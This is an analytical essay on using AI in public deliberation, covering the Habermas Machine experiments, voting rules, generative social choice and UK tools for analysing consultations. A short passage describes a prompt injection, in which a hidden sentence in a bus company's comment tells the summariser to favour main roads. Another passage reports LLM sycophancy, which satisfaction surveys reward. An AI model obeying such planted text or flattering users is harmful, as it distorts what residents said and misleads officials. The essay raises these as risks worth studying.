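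The council could also save money without AI. If the clerk read 500 comments chosen at random, the council would know how all the commenters divided between main roads and estates to within about 4 percentage points. But the clerk would probably miss the one comment pointing out that the new buses won't fit under a railway bridge. A model that reads every comment might catch it, so AI ought to help most with rare comments. But Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that LLM summaries under-represent minority views and vary with the order of the input. It is also hard to tell a good summary from a bad one. The philosopher Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, observes that researchers are far better at evaluating a translation than at judging whether a synthesis of a political debate reflects every opinion in it.

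Advocates offer the least support for premise 3. Noveck says governments rarely ask the public anything "because we do not have the ability to listen". If she is right, making it cheaper to listen should lead governments to do it more often, and there are signs that it does. California consulted residents online after the 2025 wildfires and has since done so three more times on other topics. Noveck attributes the repeats to AI making consultation cheaper and easier. But governments that ask more often may not act on the answers. The UK government refused the Brexit petition even though it needed no processing, since 6 million people had signed the same request. Lack of capacity therefore explains that refusal much less well than it explains the 44,000 lost ideas.

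Enríquez and colleagues defend premise 4 by comparing AI with what people use now. Citizens already argue on social media platforms that profit from outrage, so a system designed for deliberation only has to do better than those. This comparison is fair for public debate, but it is too favorable to AI inside a council, where the alternative is a clerk rather than a social media platform.

Most objections to the argument attack a single premise. Critics who blame distrust on inequality or party conflict reject premise 1. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* also challenges it, arguing that researchers concentrate on sortition and deliberation when they should study the enduring publics that shape how people act together. Biased summaries, AI mediators that steer a group, and digital representatives that guess wrong all count against premise 2. Officials who ignore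 consultations count against premise 3. Objections to premise 4 vary the most. Some people doubt that a machine's decision could be legitimate, some fear that citizens would forget how to govern themselves, and others expect AI to strengthen whoever controls it. The charge of techno-solutionism targets premises 1 and 3 together, because someone who sees the problem only as a shortage of reading capacity has no reason to ask whether officials will act on what they read.

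### Four roles for a language model

Lazar and Manuali found four roles for LLMs in research on AI and democracy. The first is summarising texts, such as condensing 20,000 comments into two pages. The second is aggregating many people's opinions into a single position, for example by drafting a bus plan that the model expects most residents to support. The third is representing a person by learning from their past answers and predicting what they would say about a new question. The fourth is facilitating discussion by sharing out turns, drawing in quiet people or suggesting politer wording.

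Advocates differ most over using AI to aggregate opinions and to represent citizens. Landemore refuses to consider AI as a "mere aggregator of raw opinions". She discusses a 2009 proposal by Martin Hilbert in which citizens would write down their political views, an AI would synthesise them into a platform, and politicians would carry it out. She grants that this would be a much richer opinion poll. But citizens would never hear from one another, and in her theory laws get their authority from that kind of exchange.

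Enríquez and colleagues are less strict. They welcome AI that finds agreement among statements people have written, but think AI that writes the agreement itself may end up replacing deliberation. Polis is safe by that test, but an AI mediator such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is more doubtful because it drafts its own statements.

### Mass deliberation in small groups

Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants deliberation to include far more people than the few hundred who fit into a mini-public. She considers two ways to do it.

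One proposal is Mass Online Deliberation, an idea from a retired Russian engineer, Cyril Velikanov. Hundreds of thousands of people would share one virtual room, where an algorithm would group their proposals and randomly chosen participants would moderate and rate them. Landemore thinks AI could take over most of this work apart from the rating. But she suspects that most people in such a large crowd would scroll passively, and the participants might not resemble the public because they would be volunteers.

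Landemore prefers to hold more mini-publics. In her thought experiment, all 67 million French people join assemblies of, say, 100, and organisers reshuffle the members until everyone has talked to everyone else. Since each round introduces a person to at most 99 others, this would take at least 677,000 rounds, or about 13,000 years at one a week. Landemore does not do this sum, but she concedes that the scheme would take too long and become repetitive. She suggests that 10 to 15 per cent of the population might be enough, though she admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In France that would still mean at least 67,000 assemblies. She thinks it would be better to stop when new meetings no longer produce new arguments, which AI could detect by comparing what people say in them.

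AI would also chair discussions, translate, check facts and organise arguments. Landemore, writing in about 2022, cited a Stanford program called Alice that did little more than keep time and share out turns in groups of seven or eight, but current models can do far more.

Her most consequential suggestion is that AI could pick promising ideas from one assembly and introduce them in others. She worries that this might spread hostility to minorities, and proposes an ethics committee to vet the ideas. But whoever decides which ideas to pass on also controls much of the agenda, the power the Five Star leadership kept for itself on Rousseau.

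Thousands of assemblies may not reach better decisions than one. In the Great National Debate, 12 of 18 regional assemblies arrived at the same idea, a new form of democratic governance for the green transition. Landemore thinks rotating the members would bring out views a single assembly might miss. But her main reason for having thousands of assemblies is legitimacy, since a single assembly leaves millions of people watching a few hundred deliberate. If legitimacy is the main benefit, a government has to decide how much to spend on including more people when the conclusion may not change.

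Landemore does not promise a complete solution. She writes that "we have to let go of the original ideal" of everyone deliberating with everyone at once, and that even her approximations are "incredibly demanding, time-consuming, and presumably costly". More recently she has turned to using assemblies to govern AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a global citizens' assembly to help slow the development of the most powerful systems.

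### Listening as routine government work

Noveck's book *Reboot: AI and the Race to Save Democracy* (2026) is less ambitious about deliberation but covers more of what governments do, including helping people claim benefits and avoid eviction. She wants participation to become a regular part of how public bodies work. Her best example is the Brazilian Senate, where a small team uses AI to sort the questions citizens submit for public hearings. She says senators now take the vast majority of their questions from the public.

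She also tells the story of Joca, a golden retriever that died on a hot airport tarmac after an airline's mistake. A young man from São Paulo used the Senate's website to propose a law on animal transport, other citizens supported it, and it became the basis for an actual law. But it is hard to tell how much AI contributed, because national outrage over the dog's death had already given senators a reason to act.

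Some of Noveck's language leaves her open to the charge of solutionism, and a reviewer in Inside Story called her techno-optimism politically naive. She wants people to treat democracy as "a solvable problem", and cites DeepMind's success in predicting how proteins fold. But researchers can check a protein's shape in a laboratory, and no experiment can settle whether frequent buses matter more than a stop on every estate. Her practical proposal is more modest, which is that governments should fund research on democracy as seriously as they fund research on disease.

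She also tells West that governments struggle to adopt AI more because of process than technology, and that adopting it takes thought, "not just buying a tool". She calls herself a "possibilist", neither an optimist nor a pessimist.

In her August 2026 Reboot Democracy essay *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Noveck accepts that every automated summary loses some of what people said, so she sets five standards. A summary should be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements, let readers trace each point to the evidence, let the people it describes challenge it, and connect clearly to a decision. A councillor who read that residents were worried about hospital access could then look up the comments behind that sentence, and the wheelchair user could object if it misreported hers. Noveck warns that consultation without action becomes "performative listening" and produces cynicism.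 In effect, she treats premise 3 as something governments have to arrange, since AI will not bring it about.

### Who gains the power

*Rewiring Democracy* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) is more concerned with power. In an interview with Jacobsen (2025), Sanders describes AI as a technology that magnifies the power of whoever uses it. His colleagues in Massachusetts are experimenting with AI that helps groups agree on policy proposals. Dubai's ruler has promised to use AI to help plan legislation across the United Arab Emirates. Sanders says he cannot use ChatGPT to plan a country's legislation, however good the next version is.

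Automation can also concentrate power within a democracy. New leaders struggle to impose their will on a large civil service, but Schneier and Sanders note in *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* that leaders can easily change an AI's instructions. A mayor tired of complaints from the estates would have trouble persuading twenty clerks to play them down, but could get an AI to do it by editing one line of its prompt.

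Outsiders could also interfere. Schneier warns that nobody knows how to fully protect AI systems against prompt injection, in which instructions in a text hijack the model reading it. A bus company's comment could include a hidden sentence telling the program to favour the main roads.

Schneier and Sanders go further than the other advocates and imagine AI that represents people. Personal proxies would first advise people on ballot questions, then perhaps vote for them, and eventually debate in a legislature of millions. Schneier and Sanders concede that even the modest version involves "an awful lot of 'ifs' and 'coulds' about trust". They also recognise that people form their political preferences by arguing with each other, and could lose the ability to form them if proxies did the arguing. For now, they want AI to "enhance human civic engagement".

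They propose reforming the AI industry, resisting harmful uses of AI, using it responsibly in government, and renovating democratic institutions. They also want governments to build a public AI model to compete with commercial ones. Schneier considers renovation the most urgent task and says most of the changes it needs are not specific to AI, which makes the programme hard to call techno-solutionism.

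### AI as an aid to judgement

The most cautious advocates want AI only to complement human judgement. Enríquez and colleagues argue that it should make information easier to access without speeding up deliberation, because people need time to understand each other and change their minds. In one experiment they describe, an LLM asked people to explain the arguments for their own position and supplied no new information. Participants became less extreme in their views and felt as much in control as people in the comparison conditions. In another, an LLM suggested ways to rephrase messages between political opponents, which improved the conversation without changing their policy views.

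Enríquez and colleagues say such results show that the components "can work in carefully designed settings, not that they already do so reliably". One obstacle is sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to tell users what they want to hear. In experiments, people thought a chatbot that agreed with them was unbiased, and noticed bias only when it disagreed. The program that residents liked best might therefore be the worst for deliberation, and a company that used satisfaction surveys to sell to councils would have little reason to reduce the sycophancy.

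The introduction to *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* also argues for keeping people involved because no established science determines what goal a system should pursue when it helps to govern a society, and because deliberation can produce solutions that nobody had before it began. The bookable minibus might be one such solution, since a program designed only to maximise passenger numbers would not produce it.

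Reber lists thirteen possible uses of AI as an assistant, from comparing party manifestos to tracking whether a government keeps its promises. He developed the list with practitioners from Make.org, which runs civic platforms. He says the potential of LLMs in citizen participation "remains largely unrealized", and objects that most current platforms amount to an engineers' democracy, offering better surveys instead of tools for deliberation. A better survey would give a council a more accurate count of what people want from a bus service, but commuters and wheelchair users would still not have spoken to each other.

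## Can an AI mediator help people who disagree find common ground?

An AI mediator composes a text from what all the participants wrote, and each of them responds to it. This is something between a survey and a conversation, because the participants never speak to each other. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, has become the example people usually give of AI improving group discussion, according to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong.

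Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, compare the machine to a caucus mediator, who meets each party to a dispute in private and then proposes terms that all of them might accept. In their experiments, groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and spent about 15 minutes on each. The process has six steps:

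1. Each person takes five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A language model takes in all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16 candidates, going by what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine does this several times over, the participants rank the resulting statements themselves, and the same rule picks the group's choice.
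5. Each person writes a private critique of that choice. The machine drafts and selects again with the critiques added, and the participants rank the revised statements.
6. Each person chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

Both models started as versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. The researchers trained the larger one further on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the smaller one on earlier participants' rankings. For each person, the smaller model gives every candidate a score, r, and the gap between two scores determines how likely that person is to prefer one candidate to the other:

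P(prefers a to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Suppose the model scores the main-roads plan 2 for a particular commuter and the bookable minibus 1. It then puts the chance that she prefers the main roads at about 73 per cent. Tessler and colleagues note in their 2026 assessment that when the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, these predictions and the simulated vote mattered most for winning people's support. The system's success therefore depends more on predicting people's preferences correctly than on writing well.

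### A compromise or a platitude?

Suppose five residents face three statements about the buses. Statement A calls for frequent buses on the main roads, C for a stop on every estate, and B for frequent buses on four main roads with a bookable minibus for the estates. They rank them like this:

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

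If people voted only for their favourite, A and C would tie on two votes each and B would come last with one. The Schulze method instead compares the statements in pairs. Three of the five people prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so B wins.

A statement that beats every rival in this way always wins. Sometimes no statement does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its narrowest victory. With three statements, this usually means ignoring the closest of the three contests. The method also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful because a language model that drafts 16 candidates will often write nearly the same statement twice.

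In this example B is a real compromise, since it gives each side part of what it wanted. If B had instead read "The council should provide a bus service that works for everyone", the residents might well have ranked the statements in the same order, because each camp would prefer a harmless sentence to the other camp's plan. The Schulze method uses only the order, so it would choose the platitude, as it did the minibus.

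Other researchers have run into the same problem. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, observes that people agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on specific ones, and suggests measuring how concrete a statement is as well as how widely people support it. *Agora* (2026), which describes a program for teaching people to find consensus, scores a statement's quality separately from its popularity, and gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a popular but ambiguous statement. The bus council could run a similar check by asking a transport planner to draw a network from the winning statement, which would be possible with the minibus statement but not with the platitude.

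The Schulze method can also ignore a minority. If the fifth resident changes her mind and puts A first, B second and C third, A beats both rivals by three votes to two and wins, although two of the five like it least. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that a rule for finding common ground should not allow this. They propose giving every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives:

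share of the statements they all prefer > 1 − the group's share of the people

The two estate residents are 40 per cent of the people, so they can block A if they prefer more than 60 per cent of the statements to it. They can, because they prefer B and C, which are two-thirds of the statements. The other three residents can block C by the same reasoning. Neither side can block B, because each prefers only one statement to it, so B, the compromise, wins even though a majority would rather have A.

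Chooi and colleagues used an LLM to simulate 100 voters of varied backgrounds and tested several voting rules on them. They measured what share of voters one would have to disregard before no group could block the winner. On abortion, the share was about 1.1 per cent for the Schulze method, less than 0.1 per cent for a veto rule and 8.7 per cent for counting first choices. The Schulze method can override a minority, but in these tests it seldom did so to a serious extent.

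A chatbot with no voting rule did much worse when the voters were all conservatives. An LLM that received 20 of their statements on abortion and wrote its own compromise scored 23 per cent, worse than picking a statement at random. Chooi and colleagues suggest this is probably because companies train such models to suit the general population. A council that skipped the vote and asked a chatbot for a fair compromise would run this risk whenever the residents involved differed from the general population.

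### What the experiments found

The DeepMind research involved 5,734 adults in the UK, most of whom had signed up through a crowdsourcing website. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received some training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay for statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time.

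That is a modest win over amateurs, and a professional mediator might have done better. The comparison covered only first drafts, because this experiment left out the critiques. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against the human mediators' 105. Participants tended to favour longer statements, but they still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The machine took seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

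The researchers also asked 155 outsiders to rate the statements. The outsiders judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', which is evidence against the suspicion that people preferred its statements because they were vague. They saw no clear difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The critiques improved the statements. In three experiments with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. People may like a revision simply because they have put work into it, so the researchers ran a further test in which 245 people all wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the revised statements. Participants ranked those statements higher than the ones revised without their critiques.

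To find out whether groups became less divided, the researchers asked people for their position before and after, and calculated a score for each group:

group agreement = the difference between the percentage who agree and the percentage who disagree

A group of five split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points. One person switching from the smaller side to the larger usually adds 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five groups. In the first of the three experiments, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. After most rounds, however, people reported that their own view had not changed.

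Reading what other people thought did not have the same effect. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing a group statement, and their groups were as divided afterwards as before. The paper's summary describes these people as having "directly exchanged views", but they could not answer each other, so the experiment does not show that the machine reduces division more than a conversation would. The effect also seems to come from having a good statement of what the group shares, whether a person or an AI writes it. In an exploratory analysis, views converged to a similar extent in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

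### What happened to minorities

To measure how much weight the machine gave to minorities, the researchers used a program that turns each text into 768 numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. For each question, they drew a line between the numbers for "yes, I agree" and those for "no, I disagree", then located each opinion and group statement along it. This let them estimate how far the minority's opinions had moved the statement towards their end of the line.

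On average, people in the minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised one. Apparently the first draft leaned towards the majority, people in the minority objected, and the revision gave their opinions more weight.

This is good evidence that the machine did not simply write down what most people thought, but it has two limits. The position on the line was only a rough guide to what people believed, accounting for about 41 per cent of the variation in the positions they reported. The result is also an average, as Chooi and colleagues point out, so it gives no assurance to the minority in any particular group.

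Overall, people moved towards the majority's view, even though the minority had more influence on the wording. The majority grew in about 30 per cent of rounds, and the minority in between 20 and 26 per cent. An estate resident might therefore find her objection in the final statement and still see her neighbours move towards the main-roads plan. The researchers checked whether people had moved because they kept seeing statements that leaned towards the majority, and found no sign of this.

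### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most of the participants were not a representative sample of the British public. But for the last experiment, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits people for citizens' assemblies, selected 200 people who matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. This group endorsed the statements about as strongly as the earlier participants had, and agreement within the small groups rose again.

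Because every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could check whether views in separate groups shifted in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Support also grew for encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions, while views on Brexit did not change.

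When groups that never meet all move the same way, they may have found the better argument, or the machine's statements may have swayed them. The researchers tested for this influence by checking whether groups moved further when the statements leaned further to one side, and found no clear relationship. That makes a strong influence unlikely, but the test used the same rough measure of a text's position and could miss persuasion through a statement's tone or choice of reasons.

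A citizens' assembly normally hears from experts and spends time establishing the facts. This one did neither, so it was an assembly only in a loose sense. The AI mediator cannot check facts, so if everyone in a group wrongly believed that the hospital was about to close, its statement might well include that error.

These results all date from 2024 or earlier and come from a language model that is now far out of date. A current model would probably write better statements and might predict people's rankings more accurately, although in 2024 the specially trained Chinchilla did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much newer model that had only been given instructions. People's responses to a mediator they never meet are less likely to have changed. Papers from 2026, such as *Habermolt*, still cite the original experiments, rather than an independent replication, as evidence that the machine works.

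### Five statements in place of one

A single statement may be the wrong thing to ask for when people deeply disagree. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use an LLM to produce a short list of statements that represents the range of opinion. Their best-known result is that 84 out of 100 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. It comes from US surveys on abortion policy that they ran in August 2024 for a later version of the paper.

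Researchers asked 100 people to explain their views on abortion, aiming to produce five statements, each representing 20 of them. An LLM drafted statements for clusters of like-minded people and predicted how each person would rate each draft from 0 to 6. The program looked for a statement that some 20 people would all rate highly, comparing drafts by the lowest predicted rating among the 20. It then set those people aside and repeated the search among the remaining 80, continuing until everyone had a statement. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two actual ratings differed, the LLM put them in the right order 87 per cent of the time.

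The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. When the program chooses k statements for n people, the guarantee covers any group of at least n/k of them. If everyone in the group would give some possible statement a certain rating or better, the program will match at least one of them to a statement that he or she rates at least that highly, so the whole group cannot be left out. Fish and colleagues' proof assumes that the LLM predicts and writes perfectly, which it does not. In a follow-up, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extended the theory to imperfect models and to statements of different lengths. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) compared several such systems, including the Habermas Machine, and found that only Generative Social Choice had a guarantee of this kind.

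A second group of 100 people rated the five finished statements, and the researchers then matched 20 people to each one in whatever way made the average rating highest. The 84 per cent figure is based only on each person's rating of their matched statement. Three of the five clearly supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed unease about abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. Someone could feel exceptionally well represented by one of these and find another appalling. A simpler method did nearly as well. When Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o, then a leading model, all the answers and asked it for five statements, 78 people felt excellently or exceptionally represented by theirs.

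For the bus council, such a list would show councillors what the main groups want before they look for a compromise. Its length would matter a great deal. Suppose 900 commuters and 100 estate residents take part. With five statements, the guarantee covers only groups of 200 or more, so the list could leave out the estates. With ten statements, it covers groups of 100, so if the estate residents agree among themselves, the list has to represent at least some of them.

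### From five people to a thousand

The Habermas Machine's main promise is that it could mediate among far more people than any human could, but the experiments only tested it with groups of about five. Tessler and colleagues warn that if a larger version sought only the widest approval, it might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". The more varied the group, the fewer specific proposals everyone can accept, so a platitude becomes more likely to win the most support.

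A large group also makes the machine's work harder to check, since nobody can easily tell whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes one that the model made up. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents among 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then look for common ground within each group of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. People could inspect the statements at every level and see where their table's point was dropped.

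This would make the process easier to follow, but the views of a thinly spread minority could get lost. If 100 of the 1,000 residents come from the estates and the organisers seat people at random, each table will have about one estate resident. Her objection has to survive three rounds of compromise, and in the second and third the machine works from the tables' statements instead of what she wrote. The organisers could seat some estate residents together so that a few tables' statements clearly reflect their views, but then the seating plan affects the result. Nobody has yet shown how much is lost in each round.

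*Habermolt* identifies a different limit, participants' time. However fast the Habermas Machine becomes, people still have to write an opinion, read the drafts and come back to criticise them, so mass deliberation takes each participant as long as before. The paper proposes that AI representatives deliberate instead, which gives up much of the human participation that the Habermas Machine still requires.

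### Is it deliberation at all?

Many critics object that the participants never meet. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts that the DeepMind findings are statistically sound, but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández argues that the machine gives people a secondary role in the process. Oleart and Palomo Hernández, in an article cited by *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), regard such technology as techno-solutionism that adds to depoliticisation.

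Participants write the opinions the machine starts from and the critiques it uses to revise its statements, so Oleart and Palomo Hernández overstate their case when they write that participants only rank those statements. The experiment with 245 people showed that the critiques made a difference. But the critics are right that participants never answer one another. The wheelchair user can tell the machine about her route to the hospital, and the commuter may read a sentence about hospital access, but they can't ask each other how often she goes or why he needs a bus every six minutes.

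Tessler and colleagues accept that participants who never meet miss the chance to build trust and sympathy face to face. But they add that people may be franker in private and that nobody can dominate the discussion. In surveys afterwards, participants often said they had learned about other people's views, and almost none felt pressured to adopt one. It is unknown whether a compromise lasts as long when the two sides have never met. Some people may also be reluctant to take part, as a separate study in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) found when AI was to run the discussion.

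AI mediation doesn't require keeping people apart. Tessler and colleagues cite research in which people who talked in small groups on an automated Stanford platform rated the discussions as highly as ones with human moderators. A council could let residents talk first, then use the Habermas Machine to draft a statement they might agree on, and have a human facilitator edit it.

The low stakes are a more serious weakness in the evidence. The researchers paid people to discuss questions that a language model had drafted and the team had vetted, and no decision depended on the answers, so participants had little reason to lie. A residents' group that could lose its bus stop would have more reason, and the worked example shows how its members might do it. Suppose the two residents who favour A pretend to like B least, and rank the statements A, C, B. C now beats B by four votes to one, B still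 beats A and A still beats C. Under the Schulze method, B drops out, and A and C tie for first place. The two residents have given up a compromise they could have accepted for an even chance of getting either their favourite or the plan they like least.

People could also mislead the machine earlier, by writing an opinion more extreme than the one they hold. The Schulze method gives some protection because it uses only each person's predicted ranking of the statements, not how strongly they feel about them. But an exaggerated opinion could still change that ranking. Tessler and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how much people would gain from such tactics, and ask whether people would take part in good faith when the outcome had real political consequences. The peacebuilders in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* came from two sides of a far more serious conflict,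 but they had already committed to seeking peace.

### Agreement as the goal

Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects instead that the designers built a system to bring people together and then treated their coming together as proof of success. A group can also succeed by finding out exactly what it disagrees about. If the bus consultation revealed that the dispute was really about whether public money should go to the many or to those with no alternative, the councillors would know what they were voting on, even though the residents might be no closer to agreement.

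The DeepMind researchers use "common ground" to mean what people can accept as a basis for further discussion, so a group statement may record a disagreement as well as a shared view. In 2026 they gave the example of a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which could set the agenda for a later debate or vote. They chose to measure agreement because people who want to act together usually have to settle on a text.

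The designers' answer applies better to what the machine could do than to what they trained it to do. Their stated aim was to maximise approval, and they trained the model that ranks the drafts on people's preferences among statements. It will favour an honest account of a disagreement if the participants like that account best, but not because it is honest. A council that wanted to understand a conflict would do better to ask for two statements, one on what residents share and one on what still divides them, and to let each side correct the account of its own position.

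The Habermas Machine's name has also caused a dispute. Fuchs explains in *Reason and Communication* that Habermas considered communication central to social life, and thought people could use reason in the public sphere to challenge the power of money and the state. The DeepMind researchers took from him the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will agree. Oleart and Palomo Hernández reply that he saw consensus as a precondition for deliberation rather than its goal, because people can only argue properly if they already share some understanding of what arguing involves, for example that anyone may speak.

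Habermas's writings give both sides some support. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he described mutual understanding as the built-in aim of human speech, so the researchers' connection between his work and agreement has a basis in what he wrote. But in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he accepted that a majority vote may provisionally end a debate and that the losing side may keep trying to change people's minds, so a discussion that ends in disagreement has not failed by his standards.

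The machine departs from Habermas more clearly in how it reaches agreement. He thought agreement had authority when people reached it by giving reasons that others were free to challenge. The Habermas Machine selects a statement because its model predicts that people will approve of it. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation but asks what kind of agreement a consensus-generating machine can produce. Participants do give reasons in their opinions and critiques, so reasons can affect the result. But the experiments would have recorded the same ranking whether a commuter put the minibus statement first because the hospital argument persuaded him or because the wording was pleasant and committed him to nothing.

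## What happens when governments use AI to listen to the public?

AI mediation requires people to come back and criticise drafts, but most governments ask people to write in only once and use AI for the simpler task of sorting the responses. The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, some of which attract more than 100,000 responses. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that analysing them takes civil servants hundreds of thousands of hours. Their team, the Incubator for AI, builds software inside the government, including Consult, a program for this analysis.

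### From 10,000 comments to one report

Officials traditionally read a sample of the responses, write a list of common themes, then go through every response and tick the themes it mentions. Consult follows the same order but drafts the list from all the responses. Officials edit the list, an LLM ticks the themes for each response, and officials can correct the ticks. A dashboard then shows how often each theme came up. People still write the report, and ministers decide what to do about it.

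Some views are missing before any software runs because the people who hold them never write in. In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses. About 96 per cent of them came through campaigns by four organisations (Independent Water Commission, 2025). A count of themes in such responses partly measures the size of each organisation's mailing list.

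Grouping comments by theme can erase distinctions between them. Officials first tried Consult on a live consultation in Scotland, about regulating cosmetic procedures such as fillers. The program put comments about every legally protected characteristic, such as age or disability, under a single theme. Officials split the theme up because they knew they would have to make separate decisions about each group.

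If a theme is missing from the list, the LLM cannot assign comments to it. Consult could label such comments "Other", but it did so only 47 times in the Scottish test, while officials used the label 793 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", which Consult had wrongly applied to people who gave a reason. Consult's errors were only part of the problem. Officials sometimes used "Other" by mistake or to record a negative tone. They later found that most of the missing themes had been on the program's longer first list, and they started from the long list in later consultations.

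A report on public comments can leave out a concern even when the AI labels every comment correctly. Micah Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 people commenting on a city's transport plan, 200 of whom are worried about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. Even if the program finds all 200, their concern appears in only 2 per cent of the comments, so a report that lists only themes above 5 per cent will omit it. A better model would not help, because whoever set the threshold excluded the concern.

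A spot check may not catch the omission. If an official reads 100 comments at random, the chance that none of them mentions the neighbourhood is:

P(none) = (1 − 0.02)^100 ≈ 0.13

So the official has about a 13 per cent chance of missing the concern. The chance of seeing it at most once is about 40 per cent, and one odd comment is easy to dismiss. The official would have to read about 150 comments to be 95 per cent sure of seeing it at least once.

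Real reports have cut-offs like this. The water commission listed the five most common themes for an open question about people's priorities, and the fifth appeared in 9 per cent of the answers. But the traditional method has the same weakness. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) notes that the department's own guidance recommends building the list of themes from 100 to 200 responses, so a concern raised in 2 per cent of responses has a real chance of being left out. AI ought to do better because it can process every response, and the department's tool runs a separate search for rare themes, called "golden insights".

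Instead of relying on frequency, a council could also ask for every comment that describes a serious loss, however few people face it, and publish those comments separately. The wheelchair user who would lose her only route to the hospital would then not have to compete for attention with 3,000 people who want newer buses.

Organisations can often count on a human reader already. Policy experts at the water commission read the long submissions from companies, regulators and campaign groups one by one. A neighbourhood association that can write a formal submission is therefore more likely to be read by a person than 200 residents who write separately.

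### How accurate is the sorting?

The British tests score the labels with a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For a single comment, it works like this:

F1 = 2 × (themes both chose) / (themes Consult chose + themes the reviewer chose)

Suppose Consult labels a bus comment "cost" and "hospital access", and an official adds "safety". The two sets of labels share two themes, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8. The evaluators average the scores over all comments.

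The largest test used a consultation on disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) of that consultation reports that 125 people checked 87,738 responses and left Consult's labels unchanged 73 per cent of the time in the main phase. The results of the three live tests were as follows:

| Consultation | F1, Consult and a reviewer | F1, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 0.76 | 0.81 (from an earlier test) |
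| Water regulation | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

In the two later tests, people agreed with Consult more than they agreed with each other, and the Incubator concludes that its labelling is at least as good as a human process. That conclusion is too strong, because the reviewers started from Consult's labels and amended them. Two people who edit the same draft will usually differ more from each other than from the draft, whether or not the draft is good. Suppose a second official reviews the same bus comment and adds "noise" where the first added "safety". Each official scores 0.8 against Consult, but they score only 0.67 against each other, because each added a label that the other didn't.

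The water result also involves an uneven comparison. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

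The Department for Transport ran a fairer test, in which its tool and human analysts worked separately on 11 questions so that neither could influence the other. The tool found about 75 per cent of the themes that the analysts had found, with another LLM judging whether themes matched, and its labels scored 0.75. On live consultations, where officials amended the tool's output, the figures rose to 90 per cent and 0.93. Part of the rise may be because the live questions were different, but a rise would also be expected if busy people tend to accept the tool's answers. Where the department could compare two human analysts, they generally agreed with each other no more than with the tool. Together, the tests suggest that AI assigns comments to known themes about as consistently as trained staff do, but that people still need to check the list of themes.

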